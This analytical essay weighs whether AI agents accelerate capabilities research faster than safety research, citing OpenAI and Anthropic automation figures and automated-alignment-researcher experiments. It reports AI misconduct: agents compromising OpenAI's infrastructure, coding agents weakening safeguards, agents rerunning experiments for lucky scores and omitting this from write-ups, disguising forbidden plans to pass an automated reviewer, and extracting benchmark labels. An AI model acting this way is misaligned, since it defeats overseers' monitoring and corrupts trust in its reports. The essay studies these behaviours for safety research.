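Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of the two changed as their relative prices changed. If a company buys much more compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, that suggests it can use compute in place of staff. An elasticity above 1 means the two are substitutes and a software-driven explosion is possible. Below 1, they are complements, and an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that human researchers could set one off unaided, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

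The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute depends on how compute is counted. It was 2.58 with compute counted in raw units, and −0.10 with compute counted as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same purchases support opposite conclusions because the price of raw compute fell steeply over the period, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

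The data are too limited to strongly support either estimate. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the frontier-experiment estimate in particular, because it treats the number of such experiments as constant.

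The choice between the two estimates depends on whether researchers need experiments near the frontier. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and conclude that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Better algorithms would not help in that case, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same factor. Forethought counters that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run.

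But algorithms may have kept improving only because training runs were growing. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scale. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which gives large gains only with a lot of training compute. If most important advances are like this, agents with a fixed stock of chips could find excellent algorithms but lack the compute to benefit from them. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, likewise identifies the crux as whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones.

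*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the same history. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale and little reason to look for others. Agents with a fixed supply of chips might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It also estimates, very roughly, that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. To sustain it, each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability would have to make research about 15% more productive, but the gain per point since early 2025 has been nearer 9%.

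Forecasts are correspondingly far apart. Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, thought an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Their assumptions about how AI research works were so different that new data might not resolve the disagreement. An experiment that gave research teams random amounts of labour and compute would be more informative, but Cunningham and colleagues note that it would be expensive. They suggest a cheaper option, which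 is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

### The part left to people

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether the research tasks left to people would prevent an intelligence explosion. AI never takes over every task in the model, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough and AI becomes cheap enough to run in large numbers. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations based on recent AI progress. The model leaves out experiments, so this figure assumes that a shortage of compute for them would not prevent an explosion, which is disputed.

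Tadepalli's model also relaxes Amdahl's law, under which every project needs the same fixed mix of tasks. If researchers can get by with somewhat less of the work only people can do and more of the work AI does well, the ceiling rises from 1/h to

h^(−1/(1−σ)),

where h is now the share of tasks that only people can do and σ measures how far one task can make up for another. With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's limit again. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, the 5% human share in the worked example would allow capabilities research to go about 2,200 times faster, given unlimited AI labour, while the 40% share would hold safety research to about ten times. Capabilities researchers can go on reducing their share as agents improve, but a rule that people must choose and carry out every step of safety research keeps its share high however good the AI becomes.

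## How far has capabilities research been automated?

The objection to restricted assistants assumes that research agents will make capabilities research much faster. The best evidence on this comes from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 about their own research, and from outside groups' tests of the two companies' models on smaller research tasks.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern does not set its own research questions, unlike the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028. People at OpenAI set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether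 to scale up, pause or release a system.

OpenAI's agents already run for more total hours than its researchers work. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. By October, the average was 5.7 agent days per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures don't measure the quality of the agents' work.

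On 18 November OpenAI published a follow-up with estimates of how often agents finish tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated unaided success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The other 75% can include tasks that agents finished with some help, so it is not a failure rate.

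OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. If they learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve.

The definition of OpenAI's intern includes tasks of a few days, but agents finish only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Human direction helps them finish many of the others. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. The intern is somewhere between a restricted assistant and a research agent, because it can work alone for hours but a person chooses the task and often redirects it.

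### Which parts of research can agents do?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divides frontier AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI sorted its agents' output this way and found that every category grew between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring grew notably afterwards. Attendance fell at some teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

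Outside tests show a similar pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave models a new set of longer and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The figure now doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would reach roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in another year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

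OpenAI's own agents succeed unaided slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their time horizon in daily work is perhaps a tenth of METR's figure. The two measurements used different models and different criteria for success, which may explain some of the gap. Test tasks also need clear instructions and a definite right answer, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or a quirk of the company's servers.

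METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, though Kinniment and colleagues found them improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

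### A whole project

In all these tests, the agent does one part of the work and people supply the rest. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), is closer to a complete project. An agent has to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The agent must think of the idea, implement it, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeds or gives up.

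Epoch AI tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could beat a strong existing baseline by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) does. SDPO is a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and it was published too recently for either model to have seen it in training. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 16 days on eight chips, and had no internet access.

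Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains made by breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods already in Sol's existing knowledge.

Epoch AI then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Agents struggled to make a good idea work even when they already knew it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

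Both of the original models also reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were. Sol's write-up left out the reruns. People had to check every result, and this kind of checking keeps the human share of the work up.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they note that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. Their test is harder than it may look, because it compares AI's results with SDPO, a human success that they picked out afterwards. Many human researchers with the same chips and the same few weeks would also fail to find anything as good. A comparison with only one method is also weak evidence.

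A model can do very well on METR's coding tasks and still fail InnovationEval, because a project needs every part to work. If an agent gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. OpenAI similarly describes its own research as a process in which a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. A person can rescue the project by intervening at the weakest step, so agents can be very useful to OpenAI's researchers while doing badly on their own.

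### More code and more experiments

Easily counted outputs, such as lines of code, are poor measures of how fast research is going. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) gives some possible reasons. AI may write twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before, and that is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

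Experiment counts have a similar problem. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute supply had also grown a lot since 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such counts, as Amdahl's law would predict.

Researchers' estimates of how much they benefit from agents vary widely. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without, a speedup of about 1.7. Anthropic staff have informally put their own speedup at about 12. Neither estimate deserves much weight. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample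 was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

### Has progress itself sped up?

A better approach is to measure how fast models improve. METR pointed out in July that this measure always lags, because gains appear only once a company has built them into a model. The lag is longer for public models. Later in the year, METR got access to internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models.

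METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as they had historically (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration.

This is the strongest evidence for the premise, but outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. There was no control group, and faster gains on benchmarks may not carry over to work with less clear goals. Evidence from the public models alone is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes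 that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation.

If progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs. Let a be the yearly growth from algorithms and b the growth from training compute. If total progress doubles while b stays the same, algorithmic progress must go faster by a factor of

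(2(a + b) − b) / a = 2 + b/a.

Cotra estimates this acceleration factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms (ρ = 0 in the formula for substituting labour for compute), so labour must speed up by the square of the factor, or roughly 4 to 9 times. With the sceptics' value of ρ = −0.4, the same calculation gives about 5 to 22 times. She then raises her own estimate to about 10 times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster.

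METR guessed in a July note that speeding up researchers by a factor of only about 3.5 would be enough to double overall progress. Anthropic's index of automation also makes a tenfold speedup look demanding. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out Anthropic's method for tracking how much of its AI research Claude does. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the method sorts about 15,000 tasks from internal records into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigates how staff do each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rates how automated it is. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of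 it fully autonomously.

The index weights tasks by human working time. If that means the time they would take without AI, Amdahl's law applies directly. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, unless the other 74% sped up too. Even then, a tenfold overall speedup would require people working with Claude to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. This may be possible, and the share Claude leads has probably risen since August, but a fourfold or fivefold speedup would be much easier to reconcile with the index.

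### Better algorithms or more chips?

The effect of faster research on AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from better algorithms. If models improved mainly because companies trained them on more chips, automating the search for better algorithms would make little difference. Cotra calculates that if algorithms supply half of progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to go three times as fast and researchers to work nine times as fast. If algorithms supply four-fifths, those figures fall to 2.25 and about five. These calculations don't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

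The supply of chips also limits the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to run experiments. OpenAI expects that limited compute may slow progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Where safety stands now

The argument against restriction also depends on how far ahead safety knowledge is when capabilities research speeds up. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety will keep pace with capabilities. It also warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If they do, each advance in capabilities will require more safety work than the last.

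In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. In October, according to EconoTimes, it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. These incidents suggest that OpenAI's most capable models may already be at or past the edge of what Carlsmith calls the safety range.

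IT之家 reported that automated monitoring at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. In its May review, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the argument left out the possibility of a substantial acceleration. In November, METR reported such an acceleration at Anthropic.

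### How much of the premise is true today?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents now do a large share of the coding, monitoring and troubleshooting in capabilities research. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI is probably the main reason for the speedup. People still choose the research directions, and agents working alone have not yet matched any recent human invention in a public test.

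Research that runs without people is still only a forecast. OpenAI expects an automated researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates assume that the hardest parts of research will be automated as quickly as the easier parts were. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons somewhat supports that assumption, but those horizons are measured on tasks with checkable answers. InnovationEval gives reason to doubt the assumption.

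How long restricted safety research can keep up depends heavily on whether capabilities research accelerates beyond a doubling. Suppose capabilities research runs at 1.9 times its unaided pace, using METR's figure, and each unit of progress still requires one unit of safety work. Restricted safety research at 2.4 times its unaided pace, the figure from the worked example, would keep up indefinitely. At 1.5 times, which allows for waiting on experiments, a two-year lead would last five years. If capabilities research doubled its speed again, to 3.8, the same lead would last about 17 months with safety research at 2.4 times its unaided pace and about 10 months at 1.5 times. A two-year lead may also be a generous assumption, since agents have already compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure.

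## How much does safety research gain from agents?

Restricting the AI used in safety research slows that research only slightly if agents would not have made it much faster. The best evidence that agents can make it much faster comes from the August 2026 experiment in which they looked for ways to make a small model less sycophantic and tackled nine other failures in the same way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later revised their account of the results, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They dropped "reliably" from the title and now say that the fixes "largely" preserve a model's general abilities.

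For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model on three to five public benchmarks at once. They knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the test questions. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. Methods were also excluded if they made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The table shows the best result for each failure, as Chen and colleagues first reported it.

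| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick | 67% |
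| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source document does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
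| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The rules banned training on a stronger model's answers, so most methods had the small model learn from its own outputs. The winning method for reducing sycophancy shifted the model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to agreeing with users, then trained the ordinary model to answer as the shifted version did. When Chen and colleagues let the agents train the model only to imitate example answers, the best result fell from 26% to 6% or less. That comparison rests on single runs, but it suggests that the agents' freedom to choose a training method mattered.

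### Do the fixes work outside the tests?

A model can improve on a benchmark without behaving better elsewhere, so Chen and colleagues ran further checks. For each of the ten failures, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark never mentioned to the agents. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke a failure and a judge scores the response from 1 (safe) to 10.

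The gains under Petri were uneven. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1 out of 10. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

As a side effect, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the capability check because its sample was too small to tell a drop of that size from chance. In a separate week-long run, agents worked on ten failures at once in a much larger model. Their highest-scoring method reached 48 on a combined scale, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests. The best method that avoided this reached 22. Chen and colleagues had expected the problem and written a rule against it before the run.

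Another test resembles the safety feedback loop Carlsmith hopes for. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, whereas published training recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands or more. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was directly optimising the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

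A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer, or built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, made the final decision on each suspected case. Undetected errors and cheating are a separate objection to using agents at all.

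### Agents against experienced researchers

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to propose each training method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own, and they ran no experiments. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it on the same benchmarks.

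The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

The comparison was very uneven. The agents had roughly 150 attempts per failure and saw their score after each one, while a researcher submitted an idea and never learned its score. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. By the time the agents overtook the researchers, they had probably scored about 20 methods, so their advantage seems to come more from trial and error than from better first ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the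 best agent method shared a core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

In its summary of the deception result, Anthropic said that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The matching chart in the paper compares the agents' average best idea with the average human idea, so the best human idea probably closed more than 20%.

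Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. They started each of 30 runs from a researcher's proposal and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. This suggests that a researcher adds little by telling these agents where to start when the target is already well defined. The agents still drew on human ideas, since every run began with a survey of published research, nearly all of it by people.

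### Weak teachers and strong students

An earlier experiment gave agents a problem closer to the long-term worry about superintelligence, which is how people can train an AI that knows more than they do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as a stand-in for the human teacher and a larger one as the student. They measured

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

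where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. A result of 0 means that the student merely matches its weak teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if the teacher had made no mistakes.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

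Here the two researchers could run experiments and learn from them, so the comparison is fairer in that respect. But they were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent only about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to extract the correct labels.

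The fixes transferred to new settings less well than in the later study. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement could have been due to chance. They suspect their trial was too simple, but they also found that agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they are given. Anthropic calls the research problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success.

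### What would restriction cost?

Neither experiment compared agents with people using restricted assistants. In one, the researchers had no way to test their ideas, and in the other, two people tuned existing methods by hand. People with restricted assistants might do much better than either group. The studies show that agents can find useful fixes quickly, but not how much slower the search would be if a person had to approve each step.

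An experiment to measure this would need three groups working on the same failures with the same models and chips. The first would be researchers with restricted assistants, and the second would be agents working alone. In the third, agents would run without waiting for a researcher, who would read the results and step in when something looked wrong. The organisers would allocate researchers and failures at random and score the finished models on tests that nobody in the experiment had seen.

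The extra time that the restricted group took to reach a given score would measure how much restriction slows research. The third group would show how much of that delay comes from waiting and how much from human involvement of any kind. At least one task should be hard to supervise, with an answer that only the organisers know, because agents might finish such a task quickly but get it wrong. Each group would also need many runs, because when Chen and colleagues removed parts of their set-up to see what mattered, results varied more between repeats of a single condition than between conditions. At $150 an hour, 30 researchers would cost $180,000 for a 40-hour week, which is small compared with the budget of a frontier AI company.

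Until someone runs that experiment, there are only hints. Suppose a researcher with a restricted assistant can test five methods a day. Matching the agents' 150 would take six working weeks, while the agents needed two days at most. But most of those 150 methods may have been unnecessary. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard using Petri, where lower scores are better. On deception, a method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved nearly all the improvement, so a restricted search that stopped much earlier might have lost little. The evidence is thin, because Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, and they leave open whether the gains really level off.

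How much restriction slows research also depends on how long each experiment takes. With half-hour training runs, waiting several hours for a person's approval would have taken up most of the schedule. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when a model has been working for days. If each test took two days, five agents would need 60 days to test 150 methods, and a pause of a few hours would add little to each test. Restriction therefore slows research most when experiments are quick, and these are the experiments that agents currently do best.

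Restriction might also make the search worse. Wen and colleagues found during development that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When free to choose their own steps, they would run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment. A researcher could approve these tests, but each approval would add a wait, and a busy researcher may prefer to approve one fixed plan rather than many small requests.

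### Who chooses what to measure?

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that agents need no guidance. The researchers, who work with Meta's AI research group, asked an agent to create benchmarks, which starts with deciding what is worth measuring. The agent proposed ten tasks, wrote the grading rules and watched AI models attempt them. It then revised the benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder, while AI judges checked that the tasks were still valid. Low scores for these models are a good sign here, since a benchmark that every model passes reveals little.

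Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which its own underlying model, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 90 out of 100. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in making the benchmark, scored 98. Li and colleagues then gave the agent an idea for a benchmark, which was to test whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer answers the criticism. Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the version the agent built from one sentence of direction, and 43.5 on the version it built from a detailed specification and a selected list of sources.

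Advice during the work helped too. Another benchmark, on which lower scores are better, asked models to repair faults that quietly make AI training less effective. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then made two copies of the project and gave the model three instructions in one of them, including one to use complete code files instead of short extracts. Muse Spark finished with a score of 64.2 with the advice and 88.1 without it.

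The comparison with the unaided agent is weak evidence, because there was only one such run and the agent chose a different subject. The comparison between brief and detailed direction is stronger, but the detailed version also came with better source material, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. Li and colleagues expect people's contribution to shrink as models improve.

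Their result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' because people had already done the equivalent work in the August study. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures, read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and rejected benchmarks that had wrong labels or failed to provoke the behaviour in question. Their agents therefore received a well-made target and needed no help in reaching it, whereas Li's agent had to make its own.

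A poor target would also have ruined the August study, so someone had to know that a single benchmark was not enough. When Chen and colleagues gave agents one benchmark for prompt injection, the agents closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

If people must still choose and check the measures, their work limits how much agents can speed up even the most measurable safety research. Suppose that work takes a quarter of a project's original time and agents do the rest 50 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, the project goes about 3.8 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times with the restricted assistant in the earlier worked example. Both shares are invented, but if capabilities research also ran at 3.8 times its unaided pace, safety research with agents would roughly keep up,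 while restricted research would fall behind.

### Three kinds of research

That calculation assumes that the rest of safety research is as easy to automate as reducing sycophancy. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge its quality. Some research tries to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. What he calls normal science also relies on experiments, but someone must decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. In conceptual research, of which philosophy is his standard example, no number or experiment can settle disputes, so people can only think and argue. In alignment, conceptual research includes working out how an AI might come to cause a catastrophe, and judging whether an overall argument for a system's safety holds up.

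Capabilities researchers have many metrics to improve, and Carlsmith thinks much of their remaining work is like normal science. Alignment research also includes a good deal of conceptual work. Both Anthropic experiments gave agents a metric to improve, so they are evidence about the part of safety research that most resembles capabilities research.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment, because people have a good record of judging experimental science and companies that want AI to cure diseases will have to solve similar evaluation problems. He worries more about conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades and it is unclear whose approval an AI should try to win.

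He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how everything else is checked. Thousands of agents could test, for example, whether splitting a long argument into small pieces helps people find its flaws, or whether an AI that is honest on questions people can check stays honest on questions they can't. He cautiously thinks this could produce an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without any major conceptual breakthrough first. If he is wrong, agents will speed up the experiments but not the conceptual work, and by Amdahl's law safety research as a whole will gain much less than the August study suggests.

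### Scoring ten research areas

One researcher has tried to forecast which field AI will speed up first. The forecast compares five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research to predict which will be first to make ten years of progress in one year. Each area gets a rating from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors, where a higher rating means that AI should help sooner. The area's score is a weighted average of the seven ratings.

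Safety research averages 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. The table breaks that gap down by factor. The last column shows each factor's contribution, and a minus sign means the factor favours safety.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.2 |
| Progress limited by labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.1 |
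| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.4 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.3 |
| Little danger from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.3 |
| Plenty of existing papers and code | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.1 |

The two largest factors nearly cancel out. Safety researchers get worse feedback, but they need less compute, so extra labour should help them more. This lower need for compute is the main reason to think that safety research might keep up if both fields used agents. It also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which waiting for experiments removed most of the speedup in capabilities research. But the advantage may not last. Carlsmith warns that if ordinary pre-training turned out to produce scheming models, safety researchers would have to experiment with pre-training itself, which takes enormous amounts of compute.

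Forecast scores also vary a lot within each field, and some areas of safety research score higher than some areas of capabilities research. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, and agent scaffolding, the software that turns a language model into an agent, scores highest, at 7.35. But tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78), the study of ways to use an AI safely even if it is scheming, both score higher than work on better pre-training algorithms (5.37).

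The numbers are rough, even though they are given to two decimal places. They came from about a week's work and combine the forecaster's own judgements with ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster admits that the results are sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weight on compute would shrink the gap from 1.24 points to 0.14, while weighting all seven factors equally would widen it to 2.7. Capabilities research stays ahead in both cases, but the size of its lead depends almost entirely on choices that nobody can check. A one-point difference also doesn't correspond to any particular difference in speed.

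The experiments fit the forecast only partly. Wen and colleagues' agents did very well on a problem in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, because there was already a way to measure success. Yet scalable oversight scores just 4.76. The work in the August study, training models out of known failures, falls outside all five safety areas. Agents failed Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a capabilities problem, but it was much harder, so the contrast does not show that agents are better at safety research. It does suggest that agents' success depends more on how well defined a problem is than on which field it comes from.

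### Turning safety research into numbers

If the main obstacle is poor feedback, safety researchers could try to create better measures. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a large benchmark of AI models' ability to do safety research, which has not been built yet. Some narrower benchmarks already exist, including AuditBench, which tests methods for auditing a model's alignment, and SAEScientist-Bench. Capabilities researchers already have several benchmarks for AI that does AI research, and data companies sell tasks for training such AI.

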